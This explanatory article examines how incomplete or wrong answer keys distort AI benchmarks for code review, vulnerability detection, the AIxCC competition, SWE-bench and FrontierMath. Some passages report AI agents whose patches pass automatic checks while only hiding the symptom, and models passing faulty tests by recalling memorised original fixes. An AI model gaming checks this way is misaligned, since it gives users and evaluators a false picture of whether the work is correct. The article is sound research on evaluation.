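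Two of the entries describe attacks that require a subtraction to go below zero, but the version of the programming language used in these contracts cancels the transaction when this happens. The third describes someone reusing a signed payment on a different network, but the signature is tied to one network. The fourth describes a double refund for a cancelled order, but the contract rejects the second cancellation.

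All four entries concern code for Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. Most of EVMBench's vulnerabilities come from public audit competitions, but OpenAI also added several scenarios from Tempo's own security audits. The errors may be concentrated in this small part of the benchmark, so their rate is not a reliable estimate for the whole answer key. OpenZeppelin sells security audits and was preparing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest, but its technical arguments are specific enough for other auditors to check.

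Both outside reviews use a total of 120 entries for the answer key, though OpenAI's announcement lists 117. With 120 entries, the four wrong ones account for 3.3 percentage points of the score. An agent that repeats the auditors' mistakes can score that much higher than one that understands why the attacks fail.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, by researchers from Zhejiang University and the security company BlockSec, gives an idea of how much four entries matter. The researchers tested 26 configurations, each combining a model, its settings and the software through which it works. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, finding 57 of 120 vulnerabilities, or 47.5%, close to the 45.6% that the original evaluation reported for its best agent. Only four entries separated sixth place from 14th. Most configurations ran only once, so chance could also produce differences of this size.

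Mistakes in the key explain only a small part of the points the models lost. In one project, none of the 26 configurations found either of two listed flaws, and Opus 4.6 described the affected component as secure. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

The researchers also tested eight configurations on 22 real attacks that took place after all the models had been released. Every entry in this key describes a flaw that an attacker had used, so its validity is not in doubt. Opus 4.6 again came first, with 13 of the 20 incidents on which it was graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second of 26 on the original benchmark to last of the eight.

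Even this key can't show whether an agent's other findings are real. In one incident, the attacker exploited a function that didn't check who was calling it. The model GLM-5 missed this flaw and reported two other problems, one with balance checks and one with settings the owner controls. The paper calls them unrelated to the listed flaw but doesn't say whether they were real.

### How many unmatched findings are real

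The most direct way to find out whether AI results missing from the answer key are correct is to have people check them. AACR-Bench does this for code review. It started with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised in 200 proposed changes. Six language models then reviewed the same changes using two review systems, and 80 software engineers checked 2,145 of the resulting comments. At least two engineers judged each comment, and a team of six resolved the disagreements.

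The engineers' work added 1,114 issues to the key, equal to 52% of the comments they checked. The share of correct comments may be somewhat higher if the rest included duplicates. The enlarged key has 1,505 issues, so the human reviews had covered at most 26% of them.

Precision on the finished benchmark is still low, at about 5% to 15% for every tested combination except Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as an agent. This is surprising because all five tested models had also helped generate comments for the key. The test runs may have included many comments that were weaker than those the engineers saw, the matching may be strict, or the key may still have large gaps. Checking a sample from the final tests by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

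In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in a smaller key with 136 issues in 50 proposed changes. They collected the unmatched comments from 20 review tools, grouped those with similar wording and counted the groups in which at least three independent families of tools had raised the same concern. They found 41 such groups, about 30% of the number of issues in the key.

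The researchers read the most common comments missing from the answer key and found that many described genuine bugs. Ten tools had reported the same off-by-one error, and five had flagged a page that displayed unfiltered content, which could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Other comments were correct but minor, and the people who made the key may have left them out on purpose. The researchers don't give the share of comments that described real bugs, and they acknowledge that tools can agree on a false report because their models learned similar mistakes.

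The same inspection raised doubts about the existing entries in the answer key. Six were missed by all 20 tools, and four of those six were minor points of style. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable. One of them counted the use of a Python feature as a fault, although the project's intended version of Python supports it.

In a separate check, experts read 150 comments from 11 tools and rated 36 as fully accurate. The researchers added 55 that the experts had rated as partly accurate because a later change had already fixed the problem, and so counted 91 comments, or 61%, as identifying real issues. The sample includes comments of every kind, so 61% is not the share of unmatched comments that are real.

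Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks. The researchers' main finding about the key is unfavourable to an earlier version that those two companies published.

The best count for security flaws comes from LLMVD.js, a system that Ni and colleagues ran on 260 recently published packages with no answer key. They chose these packages because the code contained patterns associated with vulnerabilities. The system flagged 112 packages, and for 84 of them it produced an attack that passed an automatic check. The researchers examined these 84 by hand and accepted 36, or 32% of the packages flagged. They reported the flaws to the packages' maintainers, and three had acknowledged them by publication.

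The true share is probably higher than 32%, because the researchers rejected any attack that relied on internal parts of a package or on a simulated environment, and they were still investigating whether some of these cases involved real flaws. Results also varied widely by type of flaw. The researchers accepted attacks for 17 of the 28 packages flagged for letting outsiders run system commands, but only six of the 44 flagged for giving access to files outside the intended folder.

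A benchmark of known vulnerabilities can also make a system look more reliable than it is, because a system that always suspects a flaw is usually right when every package has one. On the two public collections, where every package has a known flaw, 433 of the 490 attacks that passed the automatic check also passed the hand check (88%), compared with 43% on the new packages.

We can't tell from these counts how many of LLMVD.js's unmatched benchmark reports were real, but we can use them to get a sense of the possible effect. If a third of the unmatched reports and all the matched ones were real, the system's first-stage precision would be 83% instead of 75%. If half of the unmatched reports were real, it would be 88%.

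### Using a model or a developer as the reviewer

Checking thousands of findings by hand is slow, so some researchers give the job to another AI system. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to label 6,442 reports from several detection tools as true or false, giving it the code each report referred to. The researchers estimate that 98% of its labels were correct. They found that a large share of the tools' reports on real projects were false, including those from tools based on language models. An unmatched finding therefore shouldn't get credit just because the key is incomplete.

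The reviewing model needs access to the surrounding code. Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sifting the Noise* on alerts about C and C++ programs. An agent that could move through the files identified 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for ordinary prompting without that access. In their wider tests, some of the agents that removed false alarms most aggressively also discarded real vulnerabilities. Such a reviewer could reject a correct finding that had already been rejected once because it was missing from the answer key.

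CodeReviewBench also judges comments by what developers do. In its larger test, based on public projects, a comment counts as useful if the developer then makes a change that addresses it. No one has to list the issues beforehand, so a tool can get credit for a problem that no expert had noticed. But a correct comment counts as false if the developer is busy, disagrees about its importance or fixes the problem in a later change.

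The researchers compared 11 tools on this test and on the one with the fixed key. The two precision rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.69), but the F1 rankings were almost unrelated (−0.05). Developers fix only some issues, while the experts who wrote the key tried to list every one. The two tests therefore count different issues as missed, and a tool's F1 score can depend as much on who made the key as on how well the tool works.

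*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses tests that run the program instead of comparing comments, which removes the need to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. However, the tests come from human reviews, so a problem that no reviewer raised has no test.

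## Checking findings and fixes by running them

Evaluators can run the program instead of matching reports against a list of known flaws. A system submits an input rather than a description of a flaw, and the finding counts if that input makes the program fail in a way the rules define in advance. A system can therefore get credit for a flaw that nobody had listed. The grader can check a fix the same way, by applying it and seeing whether the program still fails on that input.

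### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored findings

The main example is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final in 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the competition using its database and the teams' code. Seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, all based on real open-source software in C or Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the software.

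Forty-eight of the challenges came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds an input to a particular part of the software. The other five were unscored. To report a flaw, a system submitted an input that crashed the software and named the harness, and the organisers' computers checked whether the crash happened again. They could also build the software with sanitizers, which stop a program when they detect a specific kind of error, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer.

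In March 2025, DARPA (2025) announced that teams could score with flaws that were already in the software as well as planted ones. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a fault that lets an input crash the program through a harness. An unplanted flaw earned the same points as a planted one if the crash was reproducible and came from the software itself. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the system had to examine a recent change to the code. Only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted in those challenges, so a flaw that could already crash the program before the change earned nothing.

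The organisers settled the list of flaws only after the round, so the answer key grew to include flaws the teams had discovered. They pooled their own crashing inputs with those from all seven teams and grouped the inputs that triggered the same flaw.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that reproduces a crash | 1 to 2 |
| Patch: a fix that stops the crash and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
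| Verdict on whether a supplied flaw report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a claim that a proof, patch or report concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The ranges for proofs, patches and verdicts apply to successful submissions, which lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. If a system sent several proofs of the same flaw, only the last one earned points. The extra proofs didn't count as errors, but a later proof was worth less than an earlier one.

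An accuracy multiplier then reduced the total for each challenge. If r is the share of a system's counted submissions that are accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

At 90% accuracy, a system loses about 0.01% of its score for that challenge. At 50% it loses 6%, and at 40% it loses 13%.

These rules would reverse the measured F1 ranking of the two systems in the earlier example, where A reported five real flaws and B reported nine real flaws and one false one. If both systems earned two points for each real flaw by proving it with a crash, A would score 10 and B almost 18.

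Unlike recall-only scoring, the multiplier penalises false reports, but only mildly. With 21 false proofs instead of one, B would still score 13.7, even though its accuracy would drop to 30%. However, a system can rerun an input before submitting it, so it should rarely submit a proof that fails.

The multiplier decided second place. Before the penalty, the company Theori had about 227 points, against 220 for another company, Trail of Bits. Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA's programme manager, Carney, put Theori's overall accuracy at 44%. According to Zhang and colleagues, only 32% of its patches were accurate, and it had submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. The penalty therefore probably came mostly from bad or redundant fixes.

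The patch rules brought back the problem of an incomplete key. A patch that didn't stop any known crash earned nothing and counted as inaccurate. So if a system correctly fixed a real flaw that neither the organisers nor any team had proved, the fix would lower its score. Three of the seven systems, including Theori's, could write patches without a proof. Carney lists 11 patches for real flaws and marks three of them as lacking a proof, but doesn't say whether they scored.

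### Planted and unplanted flaws in the results

At the award ceremony in August 2025, Carney said that 70 flaws had been planted. The teams had found 54 of these (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) after a review by the competition's administrator, but did not explain what happened to the other seven. The correction raises the shares to 86% found and 68% patched. Zhang and colleagues also list 63 planted flaws, so 63 is the better figure. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although the announcement describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

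DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The maintainers of one program had independently found and fixed one of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25, ten in C and 15 in Java. Neither they nor DARPA explain the difference.

The difference between the two counts may come partly from how they grouped crashes. For example, five of the planted flaws were buffer overflows in a single function of the program shadowsocks and differed only in their line numbers. Some of the competing systems grouped crashes too coarsely to distinguish these flaws. Nine of the 25 real flaws were in one Java program, PDFBox, so grouping crashes differently could noticeably change the total.

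Some challenges had no planted flaws and served only as places to look for real ones. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these, although their table of projects shows 12 with no planted flaws. A benchmark with a fixed list of flaws would have had no entries for these projects, so every report on them would have gone unmatched. In AIxCC, the teams proved two real flaws in these projects and 23 in projects that also had planted flaws.

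Defining a vulnerability as a crash does not separate serious faults from minor ones. In most of the real Java flaws, the input made the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker might use such an input to take a service offline, but that is usually less serious than running code on someone else's machine. The rules gave both kinds the same number of points.

Running the programs confirmed individual findings but couldn't show how many unplanted flaws the software contained, so the 86% is recall on planted flaws only.

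### Fixes that pass every check

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but a patch that stops the crash may still be wrong. The organisers therefore tested each patch with every known crashing input for the flaw, including inputs from rival teams. They also tested the program's normal functions. These checks make it harder for a fix that blocks only one input to pass.

Zhang and colleagues examined how many wrong fixes can still pass automatic checks. They gave two coding agents the crashing inputs for the 63 planted flaws, and each agent tried every flaw in three runs. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then spent two person-weeks reading the patches that had passed the checks. They rejected 20 of 53 fixes by Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent made for security patches.

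Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. For several flaws that made a program loop forever, the agents set a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the cause in place. Another patch removed a call that freed memory, which stopped the crash but created a memory leak. In a library for compressed archives, a patch that was supposed to block dangerous links also rewrote harmless ones, and the existing tests didn't cover that behaviour.

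Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a score based on passing the checks would have counted all of these wrong fixes as right. For both agents, they made up more than a third of the fixes that passed.

### Auditing labels by running the code

Execution can also test an existing answer key. Researchers train and test many vulnerability detectors on large collections of functions, each labeled "vulnerable" or "safe". The labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul come from past security fixes. Broadly, if a fix changed a function, the old version counted as vulnerable. But a fix can also change functions that merely call the faulty one, or tidy up unrelated code.

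Earlier audits had found many wrong labels. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that Croft and colleagues (2023) judged between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels inaccurate in the real-world datasets they examined. Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found actual vulnerabilities in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

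Risse and colleagues also found that the function's own code was never enough to determine whether it was safe for the 39 functions in BigVul and the 65 in DiverseVul. A function's safety can depend on what its callers have already checked. If comments and spacing are ignored, about 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul are also labelled safe.

The earlier audits mostly sampled 50 to 100 functions per dataset because checking by hand is slow. Zhang and Chen instead had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0 running in Claude Code, test all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in the three collections. It took about 20 minutes per function and cost about $60,000 in total.

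For each function, the agent found the fix in the project's history and rebuilt the code from just before and just after it. It worked out how someone might trigger the flaw, ran the old version with a suitable input and revised the input if the run didn't reach the suspicious code. When an input caused a failure, the agent ran both versions with that input under the same settings and limits. If the old version fails and the new one doesn't, the fix has probably removed the flaw. But a fix may change several functions, so the agent also had to trace the failure to the labeled function.

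One security fix in the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The agent found an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. With the same input, the fixed version reported that the buffer was too small. The faulty write was in one function, where the fix had added a size check. The fix had only added debugging messages to the other three. The agent confirmed the label on the function with the faulty write and corrected the other three labels.

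The agent's first attempt on this case had also produced a memory error, but the error was in the agent's own test program, and none of the library's code had run. Without checking where the error occurred, the agent could have confirmed the label for the wrong reason.

A function could count as confirmed even if its flaw differed from the one in the security record, or if the fix had failed to remove it. To reject a label, the agent needed more than a run without a failure. It had to show that:

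- the labelled function and the disputed lines had run;
- the input targeted the suspected flaw;
- the detector in use could have noticed that kind of failure;
- the source code gave a reason why the function was not at fault.

It also had to save the results, record how widely it had searched and check that it had tested the complete function.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
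|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label corrected | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Tested but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable test | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

In BigVul, the agent rejected more labels than it confirmed. PrimeVul did far better, probably because its makers had used stricter labelling rules.

#### How reliable the corrections are

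Zhang and Chen reviewed a random sample of 581 decisions (300 confirmations and 281 corrections). Each examined the code, inputs and logs without seeing what the agent had decided, and they then reached a joint verdict. They agreed with 91% of the confirmations and 97% of the corrections. Of the other 36 decisions, they disagreed with 12 and found too little evidence for 24.

The two reviewers didn't see the agent's decisions, but their review wasn't fully independent because they had helped write the criteria and worked from evidence the agent had collected. Comparing the agent's decisions with earlier manual audits is a better external check. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, or 77%. Croft and colleagues had also checked 70 of those functions, and the two human teams agreed on 77% of them. The agent agreed less often with Croft and colleagues, on 43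 of 63 functions, or 68%.

Most of the disagreements with Risse and colleagues came from different definitions. In 17 of the 21 cases, the agent had confirmed a defect in a function that they considered secure. In seven of these, they attributed the reported flaw to another function, and in the other ten they didn't regard the change as a security fix. The agent's rules required only some real defect in the labelled function, so the right label for the same code depends on what the label is meant to show.

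#### What happened to the detectors' scores

Zhang and Chen tested five detectors on BigVul and DiverseVul. They first trained and scored each one with the original labels, then rescored the same trained model with the corrected labels. F1 fell for every detector on both collections, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. They then retrained the detectors with the corrected labels. The results for BigVul were:

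| Detector | F1, original labels | F1, corrected test labels | F1, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best detectors lost the most because they had often matched the wrong labels. CodeT5's precision was 48% with the relabelled functions counted as safe and 80% with them left out, so about 40% of the functions it flagged were ones whose "vulnerable" label the audit had rejected. The detector seems to have learned which functions tend to appear in security fixes, which counted as finding flaws under the original key.

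Retraining improved F1 for four of the five detectors on each collection. But when the researchers left the relabelled functions out of the BigVul test, four of the five retrained detectors scored lower than the originals. Much of the improvement therefore came from no longer flagging the relabelled functions. CodeT5 also found fewer of the confirmed flaws after retraining. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

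The corrected collections can still have incomplete answer keys, because the agent tested only functions labelled vulnerable. Some of the 521,701 functions labelled safe in the merged collection may contain flaws.

### Flaws that a run doesn't reveal

Some security flaws cause no crash. For example, a web application may run without error while showing one customer another customer's messages. The missing permission checks that Sonnet reported in Airbnb's code are flaws of this kind. Someone must write down who is allowed to see what before a test can compare the program's behaviour with that rule. A mistake or gap in the rule has the same effect as one in an answer key.

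Sanitizers can turn some of these flaws into crashes. AIxCC's Java challenges included planted flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder or run system commands, and a sanitizer can stop the program when that happens. But this works only for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program. A sanitizer can't check whether a particular employee should be able to approve a particular payment.

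Even an ordinary crash may go unnoticed with the wrong setup. According to Zhang and colleagues, one planted flaw in the video decoder dav1d was visible only with a sanitizer that detects arithmetic overflow, and only one of the seven systems handled it. A flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tried it once and discarded a valid proof.

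It's also hard to show that a program has no flaws by running it. All seven systems missed the same nine of the 63 planted flaws. In PDFBox, one easily reached flaw kept stalling the program, which prevented the systems from exploring the code behind it.

Systems in AIxCC had the same difficulty when they judged other people's reports. The organisers sent out 13 reports, five of them false. Three systems relied mainly on finding a crash that matched the report, so they could confirm true reports but not reject false ones. Team Atlanta's system, the overall winner, also mistakenly matched crashes to two of the false reports. Another team's system, which mostly asked a language model for a verdict, was right on 10 of the 13.

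For this reason, Zhang and Chen didn't relabel a function as safe just because the agent had failed to break it. They left 22.3% of the functions undecided after testing and excluded them from the corrected collections. This avoids many wrong labels, but it makes the new test less representative if the undecided functions have the flaws that are hardest to trigger.

### Tests that accept only one author's solution

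Running tests is also a common way to grade code that AI systems write. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a system can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The grader runs tests from the developers' fix, along with tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. The system can't see these tests. The tests are supposed to accept any correct solution, but the developers wrote them to check their own.

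In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Many faults remained, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports. The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

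- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that the task hadn't mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. They import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer created as part of the fix. The task never mentions this name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests start. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too wide. They cover the three separate problems that the original change fixed, but the task describes only one.

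The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no system could pass these without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, even if every other problem were sound. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the tasks' original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task didn't require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the developers had added this option in about version 4.1 of the software. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass a faulty test, even when a better programmer who hasn't seen that fix fails it.

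OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, so it was less likely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Models usually pass such tests, which keeps those problems out of the sample.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

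An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

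OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds. Some tests demanded unstated details, and some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced. The earlier audit had also found these two faults. Other instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour, and other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

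Models can pass some broken tasks. In the review by agents, 72.6% of the tasks were not marked as broken and another 4.1% had overly lenient tests. These add up to 76.7% of the benchmark, but the best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks with excessive, unstated or misleading requirements. It may have used the surrounding code to guess what the tests checked for, or seen the original solution in training. OpenAI had found some signs of such exposure in SWE-Bench Pro, but fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

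## Mathematics benchmarks with wrong answers and problems with no answer key

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. FrontierMath relies on problems whose answer is a single number, which is right or wrong however the system found it. Such problems should be easier to grade than the programming tasks in SWE-bench, where the tests went wrong partly because a task can have many good solutions.

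### How mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath

In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of new, unpublished problems contributed by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The set later grew to 350. Tiers 1 to 3 have 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory work for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 has 50 in research mathematics. OpenAI funded the project and can see most of the problems and solutions.

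A system can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The answer is often a whole number or an exact formula. A script checks it against the stored solution and awards one point or none. The problem writers had to choose answers that are hard to guess, such as very large numbers, so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of getting the point without doing the mathematics.

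Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Other reviewers then rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues compared to ImageNet's. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate at 7%. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it used 10% as a cautious figure.

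Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records some individual errors that came to light in January 2026. On one Tier 4 problem, the grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Another Tier 4 problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and reran the models that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only two of them solved the corrected version. A public sample problem was also misstated. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but didn't match the answer key.

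### What the 2026 review changed

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June, with the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
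|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

These totals don't separate wrong answers from badly worded problems or faulty grading programs. They are also higher than the one-third that Epoch reported in May, so the later stages of the review probably found more errors.

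If a faulty problem never gave credit for a right answer, a system that was always right would have scored only 58% on version 1. Scores did rise sharply on version 2:

| Model | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Tiers 1–3 | 40.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tier 4 | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | 20% |

The version 2 scores come from Epoch AI's comparison page for the model, *GPT-5.2*. Among the older scores, OpenAI reported the 40.3%, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* is the source for the 17%, which came from Epoch's tests, and the 13% is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The comparison is imperfect for GPT-5 Pro, because Epoch increased models' room to reason tenfold between its two tests. Removing problems also raises the percentages a little. GPT-5.2's 17% was eight of the 48 private Tier 4 problems.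 Eight of the remaining 41 would be 20%, and it had to solve 13 to reach 32%.

A GPT-5.4 model's score rose even more. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4. The ordinary GPT-5.4 also reached 38%, but only if we count every problem it solved at least once in ten runs. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists the OpenAI model released that month at 59% on version 2.

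The rankings changed little, while scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The earlier formula for questions with one answer helps explain why. If GPT-5.2 never matched a faulty key in Tiers 1 to 3, all of its 40.3% came from the 57% of problems that were sound, so it solved about 70% of those. It scored 67% on version 2, which is close enough to suggest that the models seldom matched a faulty key. This makes sense when the answers are long numbers, because a model is unlikely to repeat an author's calculation error and arrive at the same 12 digits. The faulty problems therefore lowered every score by a similar proportion and left the order mostly intact. In BIRD, by contrast, some systems shared the annotators' habits and gained from them.

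### Faulty problems that looked too hard

The errors were a bigger problem for estimates of what models couldn't do. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The models had solved 165 of them, or 57%, at least once. Epoch guessed that further attempts would raise this to 70% at most. After setting aside 10% for errors, it concluded that the models probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems.

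This calculation no longer works with the error rate found in 2026, because 70% and 43% add up to more than 100%. If the private problems had the same share of errors as the rest, about 124 of them were faulty, close to the 125 that were unsolved. These may not be the same problems. But if models seldom matched faulty keys, a correct answer to most of the unsolved problems would have received no credit. Epoch had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems. None of the attempts was marked correct, though some may have been right.

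ImageNet's hardest images were also the most likely to be mislabelled, but anyone could check a label by looking at the picture. Someone who suspects an error in a FrontierMath problem may have to solve the problem to confirm it.

### Saturation on the corrected version

When version 2 of FrontierMath came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Fable 5 was a new model, so its lead over the old records reflects both better mathematics and a corrected answer key. Some public tables still mix scores from the two versions. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which mostly copies Epoch's data, ranks GPT-5.5 Pro 11th with 39.6%, just above a model with 39.0%. GPT-5.5 Pro's score dates from April 2026, before the corrections, and the other model's dates from July, after them. GPT-5.5 Pro would very likely rank higher if both models had taken the same test.

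By September 2026, Tier 4 could no longer distinguish the best models. LLM Reference lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, in a run that began on 30 August. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 in a run that began on 29 September.

GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is also evidence that the 41 stored answers are correct. If one were still wrong, the model would have had to give the same wrong answer, and long numerical answers are unlikely to match by chance. A match would be more likely if the model had learned the stored solutions, and OpenAI has access to some of them. There was no clear sign in March that this access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and 25% on the others. In Tiers 1 to 3, it scored 42% on the problems kept back and 52% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

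### Why expert reviewers missed so many errors

Epoch AI calls the errors "small but critical" and says an audit found them. It doesn't explain in its announcements why the original reviewers missed them, but the benchmark's design suggests some likely reasons.

To check an answer independently, a reviewer would have to solve the problem, which can take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but a reviewer who follows the same steps can easily miss the author's mistake. The long answers used to prevent guessing also make mistakes harder to notice. A probability of 1.3 is obviously wrong, but a wrong 12-digit number looks like a correct one. Because the grader accepts only the exact answer in the key, an author's mistake in one case of a long calculation makes it reject correct answers, even if the author's method is sound.

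The second review wasn't a good measure of the error rate either, because reviewers can only count the errors they notice. If 42% of the problems in that sample were faulty and the reviewers found faults in 5%, they noticed about one in eight. They may have done better than that, because Epoch added problems after the first estimate and its 2026 audit may have counted ambiguities that the reviewers had considered acceptable. Still, finding few errors in a second review is weak evidence that few exist when the second reviewer is likely to miss the same errors as the first.

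In 2024, a model's disagreement with the answer key was little reason to suspect the key, because the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Once models could solve a large share, an answer that differed from the key became a reason to recheck the problem. Reviewers also have much less work to do when they have a specific objection to check. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own paper from 2023, in which a co-author had already noticed the same problem. Castillo-Ramirez could confirm a specific counterexample in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

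This was a small test, and nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Similarly, the FrontierMath review is good reason to trust the corrections, but the other 203 problems may still contain undetected errors.

### Solutions that a program can check

Some benchmarks use open problems, whose answers nobody knows, so the grader needs a way to check solutions without an answer key.

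This is easiest when the solution is an object with a property that a computer can test. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224. The search was long, but anyone can check the result with a calculator, and a checking program would also accept any other counterexample. People still have to make sure that the program tests the right property. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, so this method can only disprove a conjecture.

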